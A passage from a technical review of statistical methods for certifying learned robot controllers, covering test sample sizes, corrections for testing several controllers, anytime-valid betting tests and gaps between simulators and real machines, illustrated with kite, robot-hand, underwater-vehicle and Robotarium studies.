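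Noise from the same set has a much smaller effect than a constant correction. Over 300 steps, uniform noise of ±0.002 m/s makes the distance travelled vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, while a constant correction of 0.002 m/s changes it by 2 cm, 30 times as much. For the heading, the figures are 0.2 and 5.7 degrees. The safe controller's own steering would reduce these changes. In the toy system, a controller subject to noise practically never fails, while one subject to a constant correction fails in every run.

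The first step therefore can't certify the trained policy. It shows that at most 5% of runs with random noise break the specification, but a policy reacts to the state and could produce one of the sequences that break it in every run. This can happen even if training doesn't reward violations. In the evasion task, progress towards the goal increases the reward and the required manoeuvre leads away from the goal, so the policy earns more reward by evading as little as E permits.

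One can try to extend the guarantee to a new policy by limiting how far it departs from the tested one. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds how much this weakens the guarantee. The tested base policy chooses its actions at random, and the new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as it is under the base policy. Any particular sequence of T actions then becomes at most α^T times as likely, so the violation probability grows by at most a factor of α^T.

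They tested this on a simulated robot that must reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper limit of 0.9% on its violation probability. At α = 1.12, the limit derived for the new policy is about 10%, and its successful runs are 2% shorter. At around α = 1.25, the derived limit reaches 100% and is useless. However, testing each new policy on 1,000 fresh runs gave an upper limit near 2.5% throughout this range. The base policy gets about the same limit from 1,000 runs, so the fresh tests show no clear loss of safety. For policies trained with the cap in place, the limit from fresh runs was still 2.5% at α = 100, where successful runs were 14% shorter.

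The calculation is unusable for the evasion task, which has up to 300 steps. Even a policy that drew its speed corrections at random from the outer half of the permitted range would have α = 2, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The trained policy picks a single correction in each state, so it has no finite α.

The same problem affects methods that measure the error of a learned model instead of the safety of a controller. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies a safety filter that predicts the effect of each command and corrects the unsafe ones, with a margin for prediction error. Kushwaha and Biron set the margin to cover the error at 95% of steps under the policy that collected the data. It covered the error at only 3% of steps under some of the policies that reinforcement learning then produced. The data-collection policy had hardly varied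 its commands in any given state, so the data did not show what other commands would do. The model of one quadrotor even had the wrong sign for the effect of one of the four motors.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a state x must stay at or above zero. The state changes at the rate −(1+x)·u, but the model predicts the rate u, which has the opposite sign. Suppose the engineer measures the model's error while always applying the same negative command. The state rises, every run is safe, and the resulting error bound is correct for these runs. A controller based on the model and this bound then applies a positive command near x = 0, because the model predicts that this will raise x, but x falls below zero. A larger margin for error only makes the controller push harder in the wrong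 direction. The paper's method changes the policy in small updates, measures the error again after each one, and allows in advance for how much the error can grow between measurements.

Testing the finished controller avoids these problems. Kushwaha and Biron freeze the policy and the filter and run 300 new episodes. If at most eight are unsafe, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%. They found a margin that passed this test for 68 of 80 trained policies. In 200 further episodes for each of these 68, no policy was unsafe more than 4% of the time. They stress that the certificate does not cover a policy that is changed after the test. The third step of Krasowski and colleagues' method serves the same purpose and is the only source of the guarantee for their trained policy.

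### What the first step is good for

The final guarantee would be equally valid if the engineer had guessed E. The first step makes the trained policy more likely to pass, and its 50 runs take at most 15,000 simulated steps, compared with a million for training. If the third step fails, the engineer has to retrain with a smaller set or look for another remedy.

The verification also suggests that most runs during training will be safe, which matters when training takes place on a real machine. This evidence is strongest at the beginning, because an untrained PPO policy tries random corrections much like the noise in the first step. As training goes on, the corrections settle near the boundary and resemble that noise less.

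An engineer who expects this could add runs to the first step, each holding the disturbance at one corner of E throughout. E has only four corners when the disturbance has two components. These runs still would not certify a policy that switches between corners depending on the state.

The method needs a controller that is already safe and a simulator, but not the simulator's equations. If nobody can write such a controller by hand, Krasowski and colleagues suggest deriving it from the temporal logic specification or training it to imitate an expert. They describe their implementation as a proof of concept and name motorway driving as a harder problem where a safe controller often exists. The method only makes small corrections to the safe controller, so it will not find a fast way to the goal that requires a quite different manoeuvre.

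### How much correction to allow

The evasion experiment tried only one final set, so it does not show how performance and safety change with the size of the correction. *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (Yang and Das, 2026) compares several sizes. In its simulation, a magnetic microrobot pushes a cell along a curve while the surrounding fluid carries both off course. The trusted controller uses model predictive control, which replans several steps ahead each time it acts. A learned policy adds a correction to the robot's velocity whenever the robot touches the cell. Yang and Das capped this correction at a fraction of the robot's top speed and varied the fraction.

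An intermediate cap best balanced the policy's power to correct against the controller's stability. The flow can reach about 22% of top speed, so the correction would have to be about that large to cancel the strongest flow on its own. The evasion task allowed a correction of only about 2% of the robot's speed, which would be far too little against such a disturbance. Yang and Das give no statistical guarantee.

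Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, limit changes to the network's weights instead of the size of its corrections. Their network outputs zero at first, so the combined controller starts out the same as a certified safe one. Before each training update, they use simulated runs to estimate which weight changes would preserve safety, then replace the update with the nearest permitted one. The corrections can therefore grow large where that is safe. But they check safety on hand-picked critical scenarios instead of random draws, so passing the check doesn't show how often the controller fails.

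In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records of a safe policy to set the limit on how much more likely an optimised policy may make any action than the safe policy does, given the risk the user accepts. Their guarantee bounds the average loss, and they apply it to answering medical questions and designing molecules, not to machines that run for hundreds of steps.

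Other work enlarges the set of starting states. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) begin with a small region where a mathematical argument shows that safe control is possible. They train a policy there and test it on random starting states and disturbances. If a run fails, they add it to the training scenarios and train again; once the policy passes, they enlarge the region. The algorithm of Krasowski and colleagues instead stops at the first failure, because the safe controller never changes. The final regions were 6 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. On real hardware, policies from the last stage of training worked better than those from the first.

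Where a good model is available, a proof can ensure safety. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) places a learned policy inside a predictive controller that applies the policy's proposals only some of the time. A theorem guarantees that the controller respects its constraints whatever the policy proposes, as long as the machine behaves as modelled. A badly trained policy can still make the controller slower or raise its costs. Random episodes, drawn after training and independently of it, provide estimates of how often the controller uses the proposals and how its costs compare with those of ordinary predictive control.

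## Testing several controllers, or the same one again

The guarantee from N runs applies only if the engineer fixed the controller before sampling them. The proof compares the runs with an ε-quantile and assumes that this quantile does not depend on them. That assumption fails if the engineer picks the controller after seeing the runs, because the quantile depends on the controller.

Training a controller on its test runs can make its result on those runs worthless. Suppose a controller fails in 20% of all runs, and in 10 of the 50 runs in a test. The engineer adds those 10 runs to the training data and retrains the controller until it completes all 50. If it has learned only those 10 cases, it still fails in about 20% of new runs.

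Choosing a controller by its test results can mislead even if no test run enters the training data. Suppose an engineer trains ten controllers with different random seeds, and each fails just over 5% of the time. Each has a probability of about 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of completing 50 runs without a failure. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1−0.077)^10, or about 55%. An engineer who reports only the controller that passed will therefore often give a false guarantee that it fails at most 5% of the time. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, where the one with the luckiest runs appears to be better than it is.

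Repeating the test on one controller has the same effect. A controller that fails in 6% of runs passes a 50-run test 4.5% of the time, but it passes at least one of ten such tests 37% of the time. The 500 runs together would contain about 30 failures, far too many to certify a limit of 5%.

Fresh trajectories, drawn after training and selection, avoid these problems as long as the engineer tests only once. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) describes the bookkeeping needed for repeated testing, using three learned controllers in a simulated navigation task. An earlier study had failed to certify a success probability of 0.5, and a pilot with 16 random seeds then led to a different specification. The final test is valid by itself because its 256 seeds were specified before the evaluation and an audit confirmed that none had appeared in the earlier test or in development.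 Limiting the chance of any false certificate from the whole project would also require counting the earlier attempt, because it could have produced one.

### Correcting for the number of controllers

Suppose the engineer fixes M controllers before drawing any runs and tests each one at confidence 1 − β/M. Each of the M statements is then false with probability at most β/M. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these probabilities (the union bound), so all M are true together with confidence 1 − β. This is the Bonferroni correction. It does not require the tests to be independent, so the engineer can test all M controllers on the same N starting states and disturbance sequences.

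If each controller gets its own runs, the tests are independent and a slightly weaker correction is enough. When each statement is false with probability b, all M are true with probability (1−b)^M. Setting this equal to 1−β gives the Šidák correction,

b = 1 − (1−β)^(1/M).

For ten controllers and β = 0.05, b is 0.00512, compared with 0.005 from the union bound. With ε = 0.05 and no failures allowed, the larger value requires one fewer run per controller.

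With the union bound, the number of runs per controller becomes

N ≥ log(β/M) / log(1−ε),

which grows only with the logarithm of M. For ε = β = 0.05, it gives:

| Controllers M | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per controller N | 59 | 104 | 149 | 194 | 328 |

Making M ten times larger adds about 45 runs per controller. Total simulation still grows in proportion to M because each controller needs its own N runs. Ten controllers take 1,040 simulations even if they share 104 draws. Sharing draws helps when they are hard to produce, and it makes the controllers easier to compare because they all face the same disturbances.

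M must count every controller the engineer tested, not just the ones in the final report. The controllers must also be fixed before the shared runs. If the engineer trains a second controller on the first one's failures and tests it on the same runs, setting M = 2 is not enough, because training could have produced a great many different controllers depending on those runs.

The correction is often larger than necessary. Vincent and colleagues compare two extremes for an engineer who selects the controller with the best bound. If all controllers are equally good, the selected bound is true only if every bound is true, so the full correction is needed. If the controllers' scores lie in separate ranges, the best controller is always selected and no correction is needed. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies has to assume the first and use the full correction.

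Choosing a controller in a pilot and then testing only that one often takes fewer simulations than testing them all. With 30 pilot runs for each of ten controllers and 59 fresh runs for the winner, the total is 359 simulations instead of 1,040. But if the winner fails, any further test is a second attempt, which the engineer should have allowed for in advance.

### Four controllers for a towing kite

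In *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021) used the union bound to choose between four controllers for a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 m high, but it pulls hardest near that limit. They started from a predictive controller that repeatedly plans the next six seconds for four combinations of extreme wind speeds and glide ratios. Planning this way in real time is difficult, so they trained a neural network with six hidden layers of 30 neurons on 80,000 examples to imitate the predictive controller.

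The kite can still drop below 100 m because the planner considers only four combinations, the network imitates the planner imperfectly, and noisy sensors give only an estimate of the kite's state. To compensate, Karg and colleagues added a safety margin of 0, 2, 4 or 6 m to the planner's minimum height and trained a separate network for each margin.

Each test run lasted 60 seconds, with a random starting state, wind, glide ratio and measurement noise. In the convention used here, the score is the lowest height during the run minus 100 m. The tests used ε = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶ and allowed three failures. With β/4 for each controller, the formula for allowed failures gives N = 1,388 runs per controller. Testing a single controller would have needed 1,297 runs, so testing four required only 7% more runs for each.

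| Safety margin | Successes in 1,388 runs | Fourth-lowest score | Average thrust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | −1.68 m | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 1,380 | −0.27 m | 226.0 kN | No |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 0.32 m | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 1.82 m | 222.2 kN | Yes |

They could therefore state with 99.9999% confidence that the 4 m and 6 m controllers each keep the kite above 100 m in at least 98% of runs. They preferred the 4 m controller because it produces more thrust. Its thrust is 1.5% lower than with no margin, while the 6 m controller's is 2.3% lower. Choosing by thrust after the test does not weaken the guarantee, since the correction already covers all four controllers.

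The 2 m controller is probably good enough as well. It failed in eight of 1,388 runs, or 0.6%. A controller that fails in 2% of runs would have eight or fewer failures in only about nine tests in a million. The 2 m controller still didn't pass, because the chosen confidence allowed each controller a false pass in only one test in four million. The sample-size formula also gave somewhat more runs than necessary. Under the exact binomial condition, 1,138 runs would have been enough to allow three failures, or the 1,388 runs could have allowed five. The 2 m controller would have missed even the limit of five, but it would have had a better chance in a larger test that allowed more failures.

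The 4 m controller only just passed, with three failures. If its true failure rate equals the observed one, it would pass about 65% of repeated tests.

Karg and colleagues also used the runs to bound the thrust. For the 4 m controller, at least 98% of runs have an average thrust of 111.3 kN or more. That bound is about half the overall average, partly because thrust grows with the square of the wind speed. Each additional bound adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. With a height bound and a thrust bound for each of the four controllers, eight in total, that chance can be up to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

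Finally, they simulated the 6 m controller on the same 1,388 draws with a delay of 65 milliseconds, to imitate a cheap microcontroller. This time 14 runs failed. The observed failure rate of 1% is below the 2% limit, but only three failures were allowed, so the delayed controller was not certified.

### Choosing a plan for a robot hand

Vincent and colleagues used a simulated robot hand to test how much the correction matters. The hand has to turn an egg to a given position and orientation. They generated 20 plans, each a fixed sequence of commands over 100 steps, and ran each plan 30 times with random values for the egg's density and friction. A run's error measures how poorly the egg matches the goal. For each plan, they computed an upper bound on the error that holds for at least 70% of runs, with 80% confidence, and chose the plan with the lowest bound. They repeated the whole procedure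 500 times.

The bound for the chosen plan was true in fewer than 80% of the repetitions without a correction, and the Šidák correction raised this to the guaranteed 80%.

For 20 plans, the correction raises the confidence required of each bound from 80% to 98.9%, so the bound becomes the fourth-highest of the 30 costs instead of the seventh-highest. If all 20 plans had the same cost distribution, the lowest uncorrected bound would be true about 3% of the time.

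Vincent and colleagues point out that earlier work on choosing the least risky controller had overlooked the need for a correction.

### Stopping at the first failure or the first success

Krasowski and colleagues' algorithm also runs several tests, because it enlarges the disturbance set until a test fails. It needs no correction for multiple tests while the set is growing, provided that the sequence of sets is fixed in advance and each set is tested on fresh runs.

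A set is unsafe if noise from it makes the controller break the specification in more than a fraction ε of runs. We don't know which set in the sequence is the first unsafe one, but it does not depend on the test runs. The algorithm can return an unsafe set only if this first one passes its test, which happens with probability at most β. Later unsafe sets add no risk, because the algorithm reaches them only if the first one has passed.

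This argument supports the claim that the returned set is safe, but not the exact lowest score for that set, because the test results determine which set's score the engineer reports.

If you shrink the initial set until the controller passes, each unsafe set you test adds another chance of a false pass, so testing ten of them can raise the risk to almost 10β.

Retraining until a controller passes carries the same risk. If every controller fails just over 5% of the time and each is tested on 50 fresh runs, it takes 13 attempts on average for one to pass. An engineer who sets no limit on attempts will eventually certify a bad controller, even with fresh runs for every test. If the engineer limits the number of attempts to M in advance, testing each controller at β/M keeps the overall risk at β.

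In the kite study, Karg and colleagues could have avoided the correction by planning to test the 6 m controller first, then the 4, 2 and 0 m controllers, and to stop at the first failure. Each test could then have used the full β, and 1,297 runs would have been enough. Testing the same controllers from 0 m upward and stopping at the first success would still have required the correction.

With a fixed order, one early failure leaves all later controllers uncertified, however good they are. Holm's procedure avoids this by ordering the controllers by their results. For each controller, the engineer computes a p-value, the probability that a controller with a failure rate of exactly ε would do at least as well. The engineer then compares the smallest p-value with β/M, the next with β/(M−1), and so on, certifying each controller until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

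To see why this is valid, suppose K of the M controllers are unacceptable. When the procedure first accepts one of these, all K are still undecided, so the threshold is at most β/K. Each of the K has a p-value that low with probability at most β/K, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most β. Holm's procedure would still not have accepted the 2 m kite controller, whose p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ is well above its threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

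### Retraining for an unknown number of rounds

Engineers often cannot say in advance how many times they will have to retrain. Alamo and colleagues therefore give each round its own share of β, with shares that shrink fast enough to add up to at most β over infinitely many rounds. One choice for round k is

β_k = 6β / (π²k²).

In each round, the engineer trains a candidate, draws a new validation set, and accepts the candidate if it fails at most a set number of times. The engineer can add a rejected candidate's failures to the next round's training data, because the next test uses new runs. With confidence 1−β, every candidate the procedure ever accepts has a failure rate of at most ε.

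With ε = β = 0.05 and no failures allowed, the rounds require these numbers of runs:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 69 | 96 | 111 | 158 | 248 |

A single planned test takes 59 runs, so keeping the option of further rounds costs ten runs in the first round.

Alamo and colleagues compare this scheme with a choice from a fixed list. They look for a band around a polynomial that contains a random signal at least 99% of the time, with β = 10⁻⁶. They first fitted polynomials of up to degree 20 to 1,981 samples and gave each one 20 possible widths, which made 400 candidates. They then used another 1,981 samples to choose a band, allowing no failures. Testing a single candidate would have needed 1,382 samples. In a further check on 19,810 samples, the chosen band missed five.

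The sequential scheme solved the same problem in two rounds. It fitted the first candidate to 500 samples, and that candidate failed a test on 1,432 new ones. The scheme added these to the original 500, fitted a second candidate to the combined set, and accepted it after a test on another 2,231 samples that allowed one failure. It used 4,163 samples in total, compared with 3,962 for the list.

The number of allowed failures matters more here than in a single test. If no failures are allowed, each round's test is longer than the last and therefore harder to pass, even for a good candidate. In the example from Alamo and colleagues, where the best design fails 7.4% of the time and the limit is 10%, a search that allows no failures would have a more than 98% chance of running for a million rounds without accepting any design.

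They therefore let the number of allowed failures grow with the number of rounds. If it grows faster than the logarithm of the round number, the search is certain to end, as long as training keeps producing candidates whose failure rate is clearly below the limit.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The tests so far fix the number of runs in each round, so the engineer cannot add runs in response to the results. With an anytime-valid test, the engineer can check the results after every run and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

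As *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains, these tests work like a bet, here against the claim that the controller fails with probability ε or more. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − Z),

where Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and λ is the stake. If the true failure probability is p, the average factor is 1 + λ(ε − p), which is at most 1 when p is at least ε. So a gambler who bets against a bad controller cannot expect to gain, whatever the stopping rule. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/β, the average final wealth is still at most 1, so this happens with probability at most β. This result is Ville's inequality.

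*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example with ε = 0.1, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. The wealth has to reach 20, which takes 62 successes in a row, or 75 runs if one of them fails.

Tests with a fixed number of runs are shorter. At the same confidence, they need 29 runs if no failures are allowed, or 46 if one is allowed. The gambler can match the 29 runs by choosing the largest permitted stake, λ = 1/0.9, but then a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero. With a smaller stake, the gambler can recover from failures but takes longer to win.

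The best stake depends on the unknown failure rate. With λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to grow only if the controller fails in fewer than about 7.5% of runs. The test would therefore usually not certify a controller that fails in 9% of runs, even though it meets the 10% limit. To address this, Trakas and colleagues run several stakes side by side and use their average wealth, which is still a valid bet.

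An anytime-valid test lets the engineer add more runs of the same controller after a disappointing result, as long as the wealth carries over from the earlier runs. Resetting the wealth to 1 or retraining the controller starts a new test, which needs its own share of β.

Trakas and colleagues use such tests while a robot is moving to choose the margin for model error in its safety filter. They observe the prediction error at every step and test a list of possible margins. An error within a small margin is also within every larger one, so the evidence for a larger margin is at least as strong. If the test wrongly certifies any margin that is too small, it therefore also wrongly certifies the largest margin that is too small, so β does not have to be divided among the margins.

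The observations need not be independent, because the bet depends only on the failure probability at each step, given everything that happened before. But a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some earlier step. Using the margin later also requires a known bound on how quickly the risk can rise. In a simulated maze, the least cautious version of the method took 51.3 seconds on average, compared with 54.4 for a fixed safe margin, and the risk never exceeded the limit. However, the limit was 30% per step, which guarantees very little about a whole run.

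Anytime-valid tests are also useful for comparing robot policies on real hardware, where each run is expensive. Snyder and colleagues (2025) compare two policies sequentially, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial progress on a task. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks many policies by comparing them in pairs. Fifteen policies make 105 pairs, so dividing β equally would leave only β/105 for each. As in Holm's procedure, the method instead reassigns a pair's share to the undecided pairs once that pair is decided.

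The method needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction to reach a decision on every pair of policies, using real-world data for four policies at 90% confidence. With ten simulated policies, it needed 3,259 trials instead of 5,191.

Badithela and colleagues also tried comparing pairs of policies in a fixed order, from the pair that seemed easiest to the one that seemed hardest. In a towel-folding task, a learned video simulator predicted the order well, and the fixed order needed 188 trials, compared with 195 for their main method. With seven policies and a poor prediction, the fixed order stalled on a difficult pair and settled fewer pairs than it could have. The error guarantee still held, because they had set the order before the hardware trials. A correct ranking does not show that the best policy is safe, so that policy must still be tested against the specification.

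## When the simulator or the assumed distribution is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the machine in use draws its trajectories from the same distribution as the test. Vincent and colleagues state this assumption openly and concede that it never holds exactly in practice. It can fail in several ways:

- The dynamics differ. The floor may be more slippery than in the simulator, or the motors may respond later.
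- The disturbances follow a different law, for example because real wind comes in gusts.
- The starting states differ. Users may leave a robot in corners that the test rarely drew.
- The runs depend on each other. If a whole fleet works in the same weather, one storm can make most of that day's runs fail together.
- The machine runs for longer than the horizon of the test.

The toy system shows how much the horizon can matter. With one constant random push per run, 49% of runs fail within 200 steps, but none fail in a 34-step test because even the largest push moves x only to 2.48 in that time.

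Drawing more samples does not correct errors in the simulator or the assumed distribution. A million simulated runs give a very precise estimate of the simulator's failure rate, but the real machine's failure rate can still differ.

### Correcting for a known gap

If the engineer knows a limit on how much worse the real machine can be, a small change to the test is enough. Write F_sim(r) for the probability that a simulated run scores below r, and F_real(r) for the same probability on the real machine. Suppose that for every r,

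F_real(r) ≤ F_sim(r) + α.

Vincent and colleagues measure the gap α in this direction only, because a machine that does better than its simulator needs no correction. If the test shows that F_sim(ρ*) is at most ε−α, then F_real(ρ*) is at most ε. The engineer therefore runs the usual test with ε−α in place of ε:

N ≥ log β / log(1 − (ε−α)).

For ε = β = 0.05, this gives:

| Gap α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
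|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N | 59 | 74 | 99 | 149 | 299 | 598 | impossible |

Once α reaches ε, no number of runs is enough, because the real failure rate could be 5% even if the simulator never fails.

By the same reasoning, if α is 0.02, an uncorrected test of 59 simulated runs without a failure gives 95% confidence that the real failure rate is at most 7%, but only 83% confidence that it is at most 5%.

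The gap between the simulated and real failure rates has to be smaller than the failure rate the engineer wants to certify, so stricter guarantees need a more accurate simulator. The chemical reactor controller of Xie and colleagues had a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs. For that limit to carry over to a real reactor, the simulated failure rate could be too low by only a fraction of 0.01 percentage points.

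For an average score, the correction assigns the worst possible score to an extra share α of runs. The toy system's lower bound, 1.31 for ε = 0.01, falls to 1.24 if α is 0.02. The corrected bound also requires that the real machine never score below −2.41.

Vincent and colleagues tested the corrections in the physics simulator MuJoCo by making the noise in the starting state larger or smaller than the assumed bounds. For the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the actual confidence never fell below the corrected figure. The correction was too pessimistic when the noise was smaller than assumed, because the runs were easier. For the four-legged Ant, they computed limits on the failure probability with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Each limit kept its stated confidence whenever the true failure rate exceeded the simulated one by at most α.

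These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but both the "real" and the "simulated" robot were simulations, so the researchers could calculate the gap. For a physical machine, someone has to supply α, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult. Running the same controller on the real machine is a poor way to estimate it. If the simulator almost never fails, α is practically the real failure rate. Showing at 95% confidence that this rate is at most 2% takes 149 real runs without a failure, and those runs would certify the controller without any simulation.

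Experience with earlier controllers on the same machine may suggest a value. But a new controller can visit states or use commands for which the model is much less accurate, as Kushwaha and Biron found with their safety filters.

### Carrying the distance between trajectories into the score

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compare trajectories instead of failure rates. They suppose the simulated and real machines start in the same state and receive the same random draws. If the two machines' states then stay within Δ of each other, and the score measures the distance to the nearest violation, their scores differ by at most Δ. So if at least a fraction 1−ε of simulated runs score ρ* or better, at least the same fraction of real runs score ρ*−Δ or better.

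The argument extends to timed specifications, because the score of a compound formula is computed by taking minimums and maximums. If each number in a list changes by at most Δ, so do the list's minimum and maximum. The argument does not extend to a score that jumps, such as the evasion task's score of −1 for any violation.

In the toy system, suppose the real motor always delivers 0.01 more than the simulated one. The controller removes 2% of the resulting difference at each step, so the two states never differ by more than 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If the lowest score in 299 simulated runs is 1.35, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of real runs score 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85 or better. This correction takes no extra runs, but it certifies the controller only if ρ* is at least Δ.

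Cleaveland and colleagues give three ways to find Δ. One is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the sensors and the controller. This bound can grow at every step because it leaves out the controller's corrections. For the toy motor, it reaches about 26 after 200 steps, while the true difference is 0.49.

A tighter bound is available if the closed loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning that the distance between two runs depends only on how much their disturbances differ, not on how long the runs last. Every stable linear system has this property, but it can be hard to prove for a neural network controller.

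The remaining option is to run both systems from the same starting states and measure the distances. This is possible with two simulators, but no one can make a real machine repeat a simulator's random draws. Cleaveland and colleagues also point out that anyone with trajectories from the real system could use them to bound its scores directly.

They measured distances for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar. Whenever the vehicle leaves the right range of distances from the pipe, it must return within a set time. They trained four controllers on a simplified model and treated a detailed physics simulator as the real system. Each controller completed 5,000 three-minute runs on the simplified model and 300 in the detailed simulator. The table gives scores that at least 90% of runs should reach, where a positive score is safe. Each controller is named after the safety range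 used to train it.

| Controller | Simplified model | Detailed simulator, tested directly | Derived from the 90% level of distances | Derived from the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 7.9 | −5.2 | −10.4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | −5.1 | −28.1 | −39.4 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 6.0 | −7.3 | −20.5 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 8.4 | −5.7 | −14.9 |

Direct testing certified three of the four controllers in the detailed simulator, and the distance method certified none, probably because the distance counts every difference in position, including harmless ones. A vehicle that follows the pipe perfectly but slightly more slowly soon falls many metres behind its simulated counterpart, even though it is just as close to the pipe.

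The guarantee in the fourth column is also weaker than it appears. Cleaveland and colleagues add the 90% levels of score and distance using a theorem for subadditive risk measures, but value-at-risk is not subadditive in general. The weaker result that does follow is that if at most 10% of simulated runs score below 10.1, and at most 10% of pairs are more than 15.3 apart, then at most 20% of runs in the detailed simulator score below −5.2.

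Their other example is a one-tenth-scale car that drives through a hallway using 21 laser distance readings. They trained six controllers with an idealised sensor, then tested each one 50,000 times with that sensor and with two more realistic ones. One realistic sensor lost five readings for the whole run, to imitate reflective surfaces. The other was a generative network trained on real sensor data, and it led to steering commands closer to those from real data than either of the other sensors did. With the idealised sensor, at least 90% of each controller's runs kept a positive margin from the walls, at 95% confidence. With either realistic sensor, every controller broke the specification in more than 8% of runs.

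The ranking of the controllers also changed. The controller that scored best under the idealised sensor scored worst under the generative one, and the second-worst became the best, so an engineer choosing by the training simulator would have picked the wrong controller.

The distance method gave even looser bounds for the car. The sensor with missing readings served as the simulator and the generative one as reality, and the largest distance in 5,000 pairs was between 2.6 and 2.9 for each controller. In direct tests, the score that 90% of runs reached was between −0.05 and −0.12, while the bounds derived from the largest distance were between −2.7 and −3.0.

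### One kite under four laws

Engineers can also repeat the test with a different assumed distribution. Karg and colleagues had certified the towing-kite controller that has a 4 m safety margin, assuming uniformly distributed conditions. They then drew the three starting angles, the kite's glide ratio and the average wind speed from other distributions, with 1,388 runs for each distribution.

| Law | Failures in 1,388 runs | Fourth-lowest score |
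|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 0.32 m |
| Normal | 1 | 0.74 m |
| Beta | 1 | 0.56 m |
| Pareto | 3 | 0.04 m |

The controller stayed within the three permitted failures each time. Karg and colleagues conclude that the method does not fail catastrophically when the statistical assumptions are slightly wrong.

Each row is a valid test for its own law, but the original certificate did not imply the other results. The beta law makes some values of each quantity almost 2.5 times as likely as the uniform law does. If the five quantities are independent, a set of conditions that makes up 2% of runs under the uniform law can make up almost half of them under the beta law. A controller that fails only in those conditions could therefore meet the 2% limit under the uniform law and still fail in almost half of its runs under the beta law. Only the new test showed that this kite's failures do not lie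 in those conditions.

The alternative laws were also fairly mild. The normal law concentrates on the middle of the original uniform range, which contains 99.6% of its glide ratios, and the beta law stays entirely within that range. Only the normal and Pareto laws produce more extreme values, and under the Pareto law the fourth-lowest score was 4 cm above the limit. A law concentrated on conditions like those of the three runs that failed under the uniform law could make the controller fail most of the time.

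All four tests used the same kite equations, sensor noise, short-term turbulence and errors in the initial state estimate, so the results give no information about mistakes in any of these.

### A simulator that passed and a robot that failed

The Robotarium provides a direct comparison between a simulator and its hardware. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) tests whether three Robotarium robots keep a minimum distance from each other. The function h is the smallest distance between any two robots minus the required distance, so it is negative when two robots are too close.

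For each time step, the test divides h after the step by the absolute value of h before it. The lowest of these ratios, γ, serves the same purpose as the lowest score. It is negative if and only if at least one sampled step ended in a violation.

In 100 simulator trajectories of 100 steps each, from random positions to random goals, the lowest ratio was 0.953, so the margin never shrank by more than 4.7% in a step. Repeating the test 50 times with three robots and 50 times with four produced no violations. In 50,000 further simulated runs with three robots, the estimated failure rate was about zero.

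They then ran the same test on the physical robots. One of the 100 runs violated the minimum distance, and the lowest ratio was −3.057. If none of the 50,000 simulated runs failed, the simulator's failure rate is at most 0.006% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is at most 0.6%, so the hardware very probably fails more often than the simulator.

The ratio does not measure how serious the violation was. A margin that falls from 1 mm to −3 mm gives a ratio of −3, and so does one that falls from 10 cm to −30 cm. No step in 400 further hardware runs had a ratio below −3.057. This is consistent with the statistical theory, but it doesn't show that those runs were safe, because a step with a ratio of −1 also ends in a violation.

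The guarantee for the simulator overstates the number of independent samples. Akella and Ames counted each of the 10,000 steps as a sample and concluded with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.14% of runs are unsafe, but the steps came from only 100 independent runs. If 1% of starting positions led to a collision, 100 runs would miss all of them 37% of the time, however many steps each run contained. Counting runs instead of steps raises the limit to 12.9% at the same confidence. The good evidence that the simulated robots are safe comes from the much larger follow-up tests, not from the original calculation.

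### Sampling on the machine itself

The theorem does not require a simulator. Vincent and colleagues note that the samples can come from repeated runs of a physical robot. Errors in the simulated dynamics then no longer matter.

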